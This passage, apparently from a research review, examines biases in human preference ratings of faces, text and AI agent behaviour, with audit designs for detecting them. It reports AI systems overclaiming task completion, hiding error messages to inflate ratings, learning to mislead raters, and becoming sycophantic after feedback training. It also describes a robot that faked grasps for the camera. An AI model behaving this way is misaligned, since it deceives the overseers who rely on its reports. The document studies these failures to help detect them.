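| PixArt-α | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.284 | 0.348 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.282 | 0.309 |

PixArt-α could clearly produce the requested face before optimisation. Afterwards, its image scored higher but was further from the user's request. A third generator, SD-Turbo, also moved towards attractive faces.

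Other features changed too, and an audit that measured only attractiveness would have missed those changes. In a smaller test with 300 PixArt-α images and three prompts, according to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. When the researchers finetuned a different generator with PickScore, non-white faces also often became white, by the classifier's labels.

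This experiment shows that raising the score changes the faces, but it does not show that attractiveness alone raised the score. The finetuned images also had fewer visible flaws, and the attractiveness predictor, which was trained on photographs, might give cleaner images higher attractiveness scores. The predictor was right about 81% of the time on photographs labelled attractive or unattractive, and automated scores can disagree with people's ratings of generated faces. An auditor should have people rate a sample of the images, and repeat the optimisation with a control such as CLIP to see which changes are specific to the preference model.

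### Effects on leaderboards

Raters' choices can also distort a leaderboard without a reward model. Mannering and colleagues tested this by simulating Elo ratings from the choices in their user study. From each set of four faces, they selected the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, and treated the two kinds of image as competing teams. Both started at 1,500 points. Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished with an average of 1,562 points and the photographs with 1,438.

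A gap of 124 points means the generated faces would win about 67% of comparisons. They might have won partly because participants preferred generated images for other reasons, so the researchers also selected the more attractive photographs and the less attractive generated faces. The photographs then led by 12 points, so they would win about 52% of comparisons.

The second lead is smaller partly because the difference in attractiveness was smaller, 9.8 points on the 100-point scale rather than 33.8. If the log-odds of winning change linearly with the difference in attractiveness, the two results imply that each 10 points adds about 0.18 to the log-odds. A generated face would then win about 53% of comparisons with an equally attractive photograph, and about 57% if it were 10 points more attractive.

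The raters' instructions made only a modest difference to the main result. The generated faces led by 117 points when raters judged fidelity and by 131 when they judged aesthetic preference.

The researchers report an error of only 0.6 points for each average rating, but this covers only the random order of the simulated matches. The choices came from 47 people, so a new group could give a noticeably different gap. The order of the questions in the user study could also have exaggerated the relationship. The researchers chose faces that differed in attractiveness, so the simulation shows that such differences could distort a leaderboard but doesn't measure how much they distort any existing one. An operator could measure that by having people rate the attractiveness of faces in a random sample of real comparisons, then adding the difference in ratings to the leaderboard's regression.

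## Text ratings: confidence, agreement, format and apparent credibility

Readers can find text trustworthy because it sounds certain, uses technical terms, cites sources or is neatly laid out. They can also like an answer more when its tone is warm or it agrees with their opinion, and some respond to signs that a person wrote it.

Text differs from faces in two ways that matter for an audit. Raters can often check a text's claims, but they can tell almost nothing about a person's honesty from a photograph. The features that make a text seem credible can also be real evidence of quality, since experts are often confident for good reason and citations let readers verify claims.

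### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether a language model's tone affects how people judge its accuracy, and knew of no earlier work on this. They first measured how different errors affect overall ratings. One group of paid raters scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while another group marked which of ten kinds of error each output contained. In a LASSO regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the expected score by 0.95 points and a formatting error by 0.76, but a factual error lowered it by only 0.35.

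The researchers also found a halo effect, in which an obvious fault affected raters' judgement of something harder to check. They sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so they should have marked such an answer as irrelevant but no less factual. Instead, raters also reported more factual errors in it.

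In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions about style. One instruction asked for authoritative, assertive and persuasive answers, and another for cautious, defensive and uncertain ones. A third asked for simple words, as if talking to a child, and a fourth for complex language and technical terms. Separate groups of raters scored the quality of the 1,500 outputs, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were. Since the instructions could also change the answers' accuracy, the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table excludes refusals.

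| Style instruction | Factual errors reported by raters | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported less than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive ones. The researchers' percentages correspond to only 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. But if the two styles were equally accurate, raters should have reported similar error rates. Complex language made little difference to the errors they reported.

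The raters had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, so raters who can check a claim may still not check it, or not check it well. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so tone was not the only difference between the answers. A better test would make the same claims in both tones.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and ratings of complexity at 0.53. These correlations probably overstate the effect of tone, because good answers may also sound more assertive. When the researchers varied the style, assertive answers averaged 3.84 for quality, barely above the 3.75 for answers with no style instruction. There was little room for a larger gain, because the answers with no style instruction already sounded nearly as assertive (3.58 against 3.73 out of 5). Cautious answers averaged 2.95 for quality, but about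 a quarter of them were refusals, which would lower the score regardless of tone.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, the one model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback on answers it generated during training, was more assertive than the others at the same quality score. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Fein and colleagues later found that reward models penalise correct answers that express uncertainty. This is consistent with the models having learned from raters who trust assertive answers, but they did not trace the penalty to human labels.

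### Five features changed one at a time

The minimal pairs made by Bharadwaj and colleagues separate style from content more cleanly. The researchers used 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena to test length, list formatting and jargon. To test flattery, which was mostly agreement with the user, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" To test vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, they used questions about research on language processing, where a specific answer is clearly better.

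The researchers compared people's majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork.

| Feature strengthened | People preferred the altered answer | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| List formatting | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Agreement | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |
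| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

People strongly preferred lists but usually rejected padding and jargon. Their rates correspond to choosing the padded response in 30 of 89 length pairs and the jargon-heavy response in 19 of 91 jargon pairs, after the researchers removed ties and three-way splits. Both rates are too far below 50% to be plausibly due to chance, so people don't simply prefer whatever sounds more thorough or more expert.

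The result for jargon may apply only to heavy jargon. In one example, an answer about exercise replaced "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis", which would put off most readers. Hosking and colleagues' raters scored answers in complex language slightly higher than ordinary ones (3.86 against 3.75), so moderate technical vocabulary may help an answer even though too much hurts it.

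The rating procedure could also have affected the results. Raters judged at most three pairs per feature and had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than people who label hundreds of pairs. They were instructed to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made them notice lists more. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was about, so their verdicts are weak evidence of how ordinary raters would judge.

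The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average across models and features, and in more than half of cases involving jargon. Two judges who independently chose the version with jargon 47.5% and 20.9% of the time would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon gave essentially no information about which version people preferred. Three commercial language models used as judges chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75–85% of the time, whereas people did so about half of the time.

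Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training labels. The labels' win rates, 65.5% for lists and 54.4% for jargon, don't show this by themselves. The models chose lists far more often than the rate in the labels, but so did people once lists were the only difference. For jargon, the models' rate was 47.5%, lower than in the labels. The researchers call the labels human, but Skywork combines several datasets, so an auditor should find out which labels came from people before treating either imbalance as a bias in human raters.

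### Agreement and warmth

The 50% rate for agreement suggests that people had no overall preference for it, although with only 85 usable pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 61%. However, an earlier paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that in existing human preference labels, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Hosking and colleagues summarise that work as showing that optimising a model for preferences can also sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy.

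One possible reason for the different results is whose opinion the answer supports. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters saw answers that agreed with an opinion written by a language model, and the raters may not have shared that opinion. People may respond more favourably when an answer supports their own view. An auditor could test this by asking raters for their opinions in advance, then randomly showing them answers that agree or disagree with those opinions.

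Ordinary users who give feedback on a chatbot are also the people it agrees with, and relying too heavily on their feedback can make a model sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one such case, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

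*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a follow-up quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

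Adding a signal can reverse a model's preference even if the original signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. At 60%, it trails by 0.2 points.

Before OpenAI released the update, its testers focused on tone and style and had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, and OpenAI went ahead. Those users may have liked the same agreeable behaviour that the feedback signal had encouraged, so the A/B results were not independent of that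 signal.

OpenAI's account is useful because the company could see its own training process, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also adjusted the model's default personality, so the account does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

None of the studies above varies warmth by itself, so they do not separate its effect from that of agreement. A friendly answer can still tell users they are wrong. An auditor could separate the two effects by writing four versions of each answer (warm or neutral, agreeing or disagreeing), all with the same facts. If raters prefer the warm version whether or not it agrees with them, warmth affects ratings independently of agreement.

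### Lists, bold text and emojis

Ordinary votes also show a preference for lists, though a weaker one than in Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in 49,865 conversations from Chatbot Arena. People tended to prefer answers that were longer or contained lists, bold text, exclamation marks or an affirmative tone. GPT-4's choices in other datasets usually favoured these features more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which people's choices did not.

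The differences in human votes were modest. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, and 18.5% of preferred answers contained exclamation marks, compared with 15.8% of rejected ones. To calculate a win rate for answers with exclamation marks, an auditor needs to know how often only one answer in a pair had them. If one answer's use of exclamation marks were unrelated to the other's, the answer with them would have won about 55% of those pairs. The win rate would be higher if both answers to a question tended to use them.

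The researchers then removed one feature at a time from model answers, making 200 pairs for each feature, and tested preference models on them. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with emojis in 86.8%. FsfairX, a reward model trained on a large mixture of public datasets, also preferred bold text (95.5%) but chose the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs. People did not judge these pairs, so the figures measure only the models' preferences.

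A reward model can learn a format bias from very few labels. Zhang and colleagues trained one on data from which they had removed every example containing lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. Adding 0.7% as many pairs as the original data contained, at most about 500, raised the rate to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

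These added pairs were unusually consistent because the responses differed only in format, and the one with the favored format was always labeled as preferred. Five hundred ordinary pairs with the same formats would probably have less effect, since content would decide many of them. However, the experiment shows why an auditor shouldn't dismiss a bias just because it affects under 1% of labels. One vendor, or one batch with an unusual rubric, could easily supply that many biased labels.

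The bias also affected generated text. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five answers to each prompt, used their reward models to pick the best and worst, and trained the language model on those pairs. The language model already used lists and bold text often, and it used them more after training. Removing examples with those formats from the reward model's training data did not prevent the increase.

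Formatting can improve an answer. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow but may add nothing to a casual reply, so an auditor should test formatting's effect on ratings separately for instructions, explanations and casual conversation.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations bear more directly on accuracy than formatting does, if the source supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether users distinguish useful citations from irrelevant ones. They collected about 12,000 votes from visitors who compared answers from two anonymous chatbots that could search the web. Using a regression like the one Chatbot Arena uses to adjust for style, they found that answers citing more sources tended to win.

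For about 800 conversations, a language model broke each answer into individual claims and judged whether the cited web page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The regression coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. A one-unit advantage in either kind, on the researchers' normalised scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

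The two coefficients are so close that users may have been responding to the presence of citations without checking them. But there are other explanations. Longer and more thorough answers have room for more citations of every kind. Some "irrelevant" citations were to pages on a related topic, or were attached to inferences that went slightly beyond the page, and users may reasonably have found them useful. Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational and call for more controlled tests.

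Expert raters with access to the cited sources seem to judge citations differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. Its mixed-effects model included the number of citations and their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer spread its citations over different sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

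This does not directly contradict the Search Arena result, because the model held diversity constant. Suppose one answer cites four sources once each and another cites the same four sources twice each. Their diversity is equal, so the negative coefficient on citation count means that experts tended to prefer the first answer. If an answer instead cites four additional sources, its diversity and citation count both rise, and these have opposite effects on the predicted preference.

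In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhDs, answers whose citations did not match their reference lists lost more often. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning. These raters apparently noticed a fault that an inattentive reader would miss. But the results are correlational, and the experts differed from Search Arena's visitors in their knowledge, their questions and the kind of answers they saw, so expertise may not explain why the two groups' ratings differed.

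Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four language models, which could not open the sources. In the larger dataset, greater diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 points among people. In the smaller one, the language models did not penalise mismatched citations as people did. When the researchers altered only the reference lists, random incorrect past years lowered the models' preference for an answer more than future years did, even though future years are impossible. A developer who replaces expert raters with such models would therefore get labels with different citation biases from the experts' labels.

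To test whether irrelevant citations influence raters, a researcher could take answers with supporting citations and make two more versions of each, one with irrelevant citations and one with none, leaving every claim unchanged. If raters prefer irrelevant citations to none, the presence of citations alone affects their choice. If they also prefer supporting citations to irrelevant ones, they are checking at least some of the sources.

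### Believing that a person wrote the text

Perceived authenticity can affect ratings of text even when the words stay the same. When Haverals and Martin randomly varied authorship labels, people favoured passages labelled as human. In *Label Over Logic*, participants said they strongly preferred comments labelled as written by a human, with or without help from AI. Many described human comments as more authentic, emotionally grounded and reflective of lived experience. Participants were also more susceptible to flawed reasoning under these labels.

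A label can also affect how caring a text seems. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, advice labelled as AI scored 3.08 for emotional empathy, compared with 3.41 for advice labelled as human. The text itself made a larger difference to ratings of overall quality, which averaged 4.05 for advice written by a language model and 3.46 for advice written by humans. This difference did not depend significantly on the label.

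Readers may also value a text more if they think it took effort to write. In *Know Your Author*, participants estimated that a short story labelled as human-written had taken about 148 minutes to write, far longer than when the same story was labelled as AI-written. Readers who inferred more effort enjoyed the story more, even among those who saw the AI label. However, the label had no reliable effect on enjoyment, and enjoying the story may have led readers to infer that it took longer to write. The poem ratings that Chen and colleagues reanalysed also don't show whether perceived effort influenced enjoyment or the reverse.

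Raters' beliefs about who wrote a text matter less if they assume that an AI wrote everything. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants saw identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by people but attributed either to a person or to an AI. Attributing the profiles to an AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. Raters who compare two chatbot answers usually know that both came from an AI, so this effect is unlikely to distort their choices.

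### Measuring trustworthiness itself

Jakesch and colleagues measured trust directly, but they varied the stated author rather than the text, and participants did not choose between answers. The studies of preference labels measured features that might make an answer seem trustworthy, but did not ask how trustworthy it seemed. Hosking and colleagues came closest to asking this when they had raters judge how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, but a reader can find an answer persuasive in tone and still distrust it.

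These studies therefore assume but do not show that features of the text affect how trustworthy an answer seems, and that this in turn affects the preference label. People might choose assertive answers because they trust them, because they find them easier to read, or because hedged answers seem less useful. They might prefer lists because lists are easier to scan.

An auditor could test the link by applying the face studies' seven-point trust scale to minimal pairs of text, after checking that both versions in each pair make the same claims. One group would rate how trustworthy each version seems, and a second group would choose the more accurate version. Suppose the assertive version scores 0.8 points higher for trust and wins 56% of comparisons, which is 0.24 in log-odds. If each point of trust adds 0.20 to the log-odds, as in the earlier invented regression, trust would account for 0.16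 of the 0.24, or two-thirds of the effect.

That calculation would be reliable only if nothing else that changes with trust, such as apparent competence or ease of reading, affects the choice. The auditor should therefore collect ratings of those impressions too, and vary trust in more than one way. If a more assertive tone, a relevant citation and a named expert all raise trust in a response, but only the assertive tone makes raters choose it more often, trust is probably not the reason.

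## Ratings of agent and robot behaviour, and how to test whether a bias carries over

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages, editing files or moving a robot arm. Raters can see all of a portrait, but they usually see only part of an agent's work, such as a video from one camera, a log, or the agent's own summary. They may also have to choose before anyone knows whether the work succeeded. Their impressions can then influence the choice more, and even unbiased raters can reward the wrong behaviour.

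### Judging from one camera

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from research by Christiano and colleagues. A robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human comparisons instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to estimate depth.

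These raters could choose an apparent grasp even if they preferred a real one, because the two looked alike in the video. More labels from the same camera would have repeated the mistake. An auditor of behaviour ratings therefore needs a record of what each rater saw as well as what the rater chose.

Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while to understand the situation in a short clip, and that the reward model learned more from a comparison of longer clips. They suspect that confusing short clips are one reason an agent trained on human feedback failed to learn the first level of the Atari game Qbert.

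Because games and simulations have a built-in score, the researchers could also compare human labels with labels computed from that score. On the simulated robot tasks, human labels were typically between half as efficient as the score-based labels and equally efficient. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent learned more than an agent trained on the game's own score. Ratings that depart from the score can therefore still be useful. The auditor should decide in advance whether partial progress counts towards the target quality.

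### A theory of rating with missing information

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. They assume that a rater considers every sequence of events that fits the visible evidence, judges how likely each one is, and averages their values:

apparent value = sum over possible sequences of (rater's belief in the sequence × its true value)

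The rater then chooses between two runs by the Bradley–Terry rule, with apparent values in place of true ones. The reward model learns the apparent values, and the policy learns to raise them.

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. The rater reads only the log, so an empty log could mean that the agent never tried the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. The table uses invented values and assumes the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure.

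| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeded | 6 | Success | 6 |
| It failed and the agent showed the error | −2 | An error | −2 |
| It failed and the agent hid the error | −3 | Nothing | −0.6 |
| The agent did not try | 0 | Nothing | −0.6 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that shows its errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 on average. An agent that hides them is worth only 1.5, but its apparent value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7, so RLHF favours hiding. With these values, showing errors gets the higher rating only if the rater thinks the chance that an empty log hides a failure is more than two-thirds. When Lang and colleagues simulated a similar case with an artificial rater, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of rater suspicion their theory predicted.

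They call this behaviour deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy gets better ratings while raters overestimate its work by more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real performance to keep raters from underestimating its work. For example, if a successful installation normally prints no message and raters distrust that silence, the agent learns to print a long, unwanted log.

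Lang and colleagues prove that one kind of RLHF failure always involves at least one of these two problems, provided that the same events always produce the same visible evidence. If the policy with the highest apparent value is not one of the truly best policies, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that doesn't have the highest apparent value.

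A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for this only in some cases. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer cannot tell from the ratings how much the rater would value each case separately.

The theory assumes a rater who cares only about the true outcome and reasons consistently from the evidence. An auditor who finds that raters favour short, clean logs therefore can't tell whether they like tidiness or lack information. To find out, the auditor can randomly assign half the raters to see the usual view and half to see the complete record, including the final state of the system. If the preference disappears with the complete record, missing information is the likely cause. If raters with the complete record still prefer the tidier of two runs with equally good outcomes, they are probably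 responding to the tidiness itself.

### When the agent reports on its own work

Lang and colleagues leave out the possibility that an agent tells the rater how the task went. Recent tests have found these reports are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

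*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the state of the software they were working on. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signalled completion reported success in 75.8% of their failed runs. Automated judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, so a long log can make a failed run look better.

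Some false reports are hard to catch because most of what they describe is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done." A rater who checked only the tests would have found nothing wrong.

These figures describe only the agents. A false report affects a preference label only if the rater believes it, so the auditor also needs to know how often raters notice that a report is false.

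### How people's judgements compare with verified results

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants worked with the agent on three tasks, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium pass. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

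In the second study, participants used three summaries of the agent's work to judge whether its answer to a question was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A sensible-looking plan can mislead raters in the same way as a confident tone, because it can be evidence of a good result but can also hide a mistake in one step.

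The third study compared the standard display with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 participants, these estimates are uncertain, but they are a reason not to use raters' confidence as a measure of their accuracy.

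In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) controlled the errors that a coding agent made. Each of the 36 participants completed programming tasks with the agent, which sometimes produced correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes introduced one that made the checks fail. Participants readily found the defects when a check failed. They often missed the defects that passed but remained highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not reveal the problem or misread the evidence when they found it.

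It can also be hard to find where a failed run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person and an AI model each looked for the step where an agent made its mistake. One answered "no mistake" for 11 of 30 failed runs, and the other for 7. On ten decoys where they should have marked nothing, one marked a single run and the other none, so both missed mistakes more often than they reported false ones.

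Ratings of physical robots allow a more direct comparison between preference and success. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators watched two robot policies attempt the same task, estimated how far each had succeeded, and said which they preferred. In 11% of comparisons, they preferred a policy that they had estimated to be equally or less successful than the other. Evaluators commented on "sluggish movements" in one robot and "more decisive motions" in another.

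The 11% doesn't measure bias, because a robot that succeeds on its first attempt may be better than one that succeeds by luck after several. The same person also gave both judgements, so a good impression could have raised the success estimate and hidden some of the disagreement. An auditor could have software or a second group verify the outcome of each run, then test whether decisive movement predicts preference among runs with the same outcome.

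*RobotArena ∞* (2025) uses simulation to make the comparison fairer. Both robots start from the same conditions with the same instruction, and raters don't know which policy they are watching. Raters must also explain each choice in writing, which the researchers say made the labels more accurate.

Even a verified outcome can be the wrong standard if the user changes the task. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) scored agents against the original instruction and had simulated users rate their satisfaction. In 138 of the 343 runs that lost points over the agent's actions, the agent had correctly stopped because the user asked it to. The simulated users called 62% of those 138 tasks done, which was arguably fair. Because the users were simulated, their ratings show how the two measures can differ, but not how often human raters would disagree with a benchmark.

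### Ratings that train the agent to hide its errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how rewarding models for convincing raters affects raters' accuracy. They gave people three minutes to judge whether an answer about a long passage was correct, or ten minutes to judge a short program. People misjudged roughly three to four in ten outputs before RLHF and roughly five to six in ten afterwards, although the models' accuracy had barely changed.

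The programming experiment suggests how this happens. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely even more on tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

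The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the change is weak evidence about current systems. The study also varied the training rather than a single impression such as confidence. It shows that an auditor who measures raters' accuracy only before the policy is trained may overestimate their accuracy on the trained policy's outputs.

### Rating before the outcome is known

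A rater may judge an agent's investment plan or a recommended purchase months before the result is clear. The rating then depends on a prediction, which the agent can influence. *RLHS* (2025) makes this argument about chatbots that advise customers. If users rate their satisfaction immediately, training rewards a chatbot for raising their expectations, whether or not the purchase later suits them. *RLHS* compares this immediate feedback with feedback that evaluators give after seeing a simulated outcome.

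An auditor can use the same comparison to measure the problem. Raters see two agents' recommendations, and a random half of the raters also learn how each one turned out. Suppose the more optimistic recommendation wins 65% of the time among raters who don't know the outcome and 50% among those who do. The 15-point difference measures how much the missing outcome affects the labels, but optimism may not be the reason, because the recommendations may differ in other ways. To test whether it is, the auditor would have to vary the optimism while keeping the recommendation the same.

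### Isolating trust in behaviour ratings

These studies show that people miss errors, accept false reports and sometimes prefer one of two equally successful robots. None of them isolates perceived trustworthiness or perceived authenticity, so they do not show that either changed people's choices.

A suitable experiment would start with completed runs, including successes and failures, whose outcomes the auditor has verified. For each run, the auditor writes two final reports that make exactly the same claims, one in an assured tone and one in a plain tone. One group rates how trustworthy the agent seems from each version. Another group sees the log with one of the two reports and judges whether the task succeeded. If the assured report raises belief in success by the same amount for successful and failed runs, raters are responding to the tone. If it raises belief only for failed runs, raters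 may have confirmed the successes from the log and relied on the tone when they could not find the error.

Such experiments are probably scarce partly because they take so much rater time. Detecting a 53% win rate takes about 2,180 independent judgements. Raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments spent about four seconds on each pair, and at that rate the judgements would take about 2.4 hours. At ten minutes per pair of agent runs, they would take about 363 hours, before allowing for repeated raters.

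### What might carry over from images

There is so little direct evidence on ratings of behaviour that a developer may want to apply the findings from face images. How reasonable that is depends on whether the developer carries over the method of checking for bias, the direction of the bias, or its size.

The method of detecting bias carries over most easily, since regressions and minimal pairs work the same way for robot videos as for portraits or text. An auditor of behaviour ratings also has to record what raters could see, whether they knew the outcome, and whether they relied on the agent's report.

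We have much less reason to assume that the direction of a bias carries over. In text, people favoured lists but rejected heavy jargon, although both might seem to signal expertise. Attractive faces sometimes seem more real and sometimes less. Smooth, human-like robot movement might reassure one rater and unsettle another, so its effect needs its own test.

The size of the bias is the feature least likely to carry over, even if raters respond to trust equally strongly in each medium. Suppose a difference in trust always adds 0.2 to the log-odds of being preferred. Between two images of equal quality, the one that seems more trustworthy wins 55% of the time instead of 50%. If one robot is clearly better, by 2 in log-odds, it wins 88% of the time when the two seem equally trustworthy and 86% when the other seems more trustworthy. The same response to trust therefore changes five labels in a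 hundred in the image dataset and about two in the robot dataset.

### Skill at spotting fakes in faces and voices

Ivory and colleagues tested whether a related ability, detecting synthetic content, carries over from faces to voices. The 172 people who judged real and synthetic faces in their experiment also judged 20 real voices and 20 cloned ones. Half started with the faces and half with the voices. The relationship between skill on the two tasks was not significant (p = .053), and skill on one explained only about 2% of the variation in skill on the other.

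That result is weaker evidence against a common ability than it first appears. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.29. Each person judged only 40 items per task, so the skill scores are noisy. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests reliabilities of about 0.6 for faces and 0.25 for voices. Correcting for this noise would raise the correlation to nearly 0.4, with an interval from about 0 to 0.75. Ivory and colleagues also say that the experiment's design may explain part of the result.

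People who leaned towards answering "real" for faces were also slightly more likely to do so for voices (p = .030). Confidence carried over more strongly, with average confidence on one task explaining 66% of the variation in average confidence on the other. For faces, people's confidence in an answer was a useful guide to whether it was correct, but for voices it was slightly worse than chance. A rater who is confident and accurate with images may therefore be just as confident but much less accurate in another medium.

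The experiment measured how well people detect synthetic content, not what they prefer. A person who cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one could still always choose the voice that seems more human. A bias towards perceived authenticity could therefore carry over between media even if the ability to detect synthetic content does not. The result is a good reason not to assume that raters behave alike across media, but it does not show that preference biases fail to carry over.

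### Testing the same raters on images, text and behaviour

A direct test would have the same people compare pairs of images, pairs of text answers and pairs of agent runs, in random order. The two outputs in each pair should be equal in verified quality but differ in how trustworthy they seem to a separate group, which rates all three media on one scale. The auditor then estimates each rater's trust coefficient in each medium, as in the regression with random slopes.

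The average coefficient in each medium shows whether the direction of the bias carries over. The correlation between raters' coefficients shows whether the people who rely most on trust when judging images also do so when judging behaviour. If all raters shared the same moderate bias in all three media, the bias would carry over, but there would be almost no differences between raters to correlate.

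Chance errors in each rater's coefficients pull the observed correlation towards zero. The standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

If the observed correlation between image and behaviour coefficients is 0.20 and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.20 / √0.30, or about 0.37. The auditor can estimate the reliabilities from two halves of each rater's comparisons, much as Re Depaolini and Hasson did with two halves of their participants. The formula only works with coefficients calculated from each rater's choices alone, because the regression with random slopes pulls its estimates towards the average. Alternatively, the auditor can estimate the correlation directly with one regression covering all three media.

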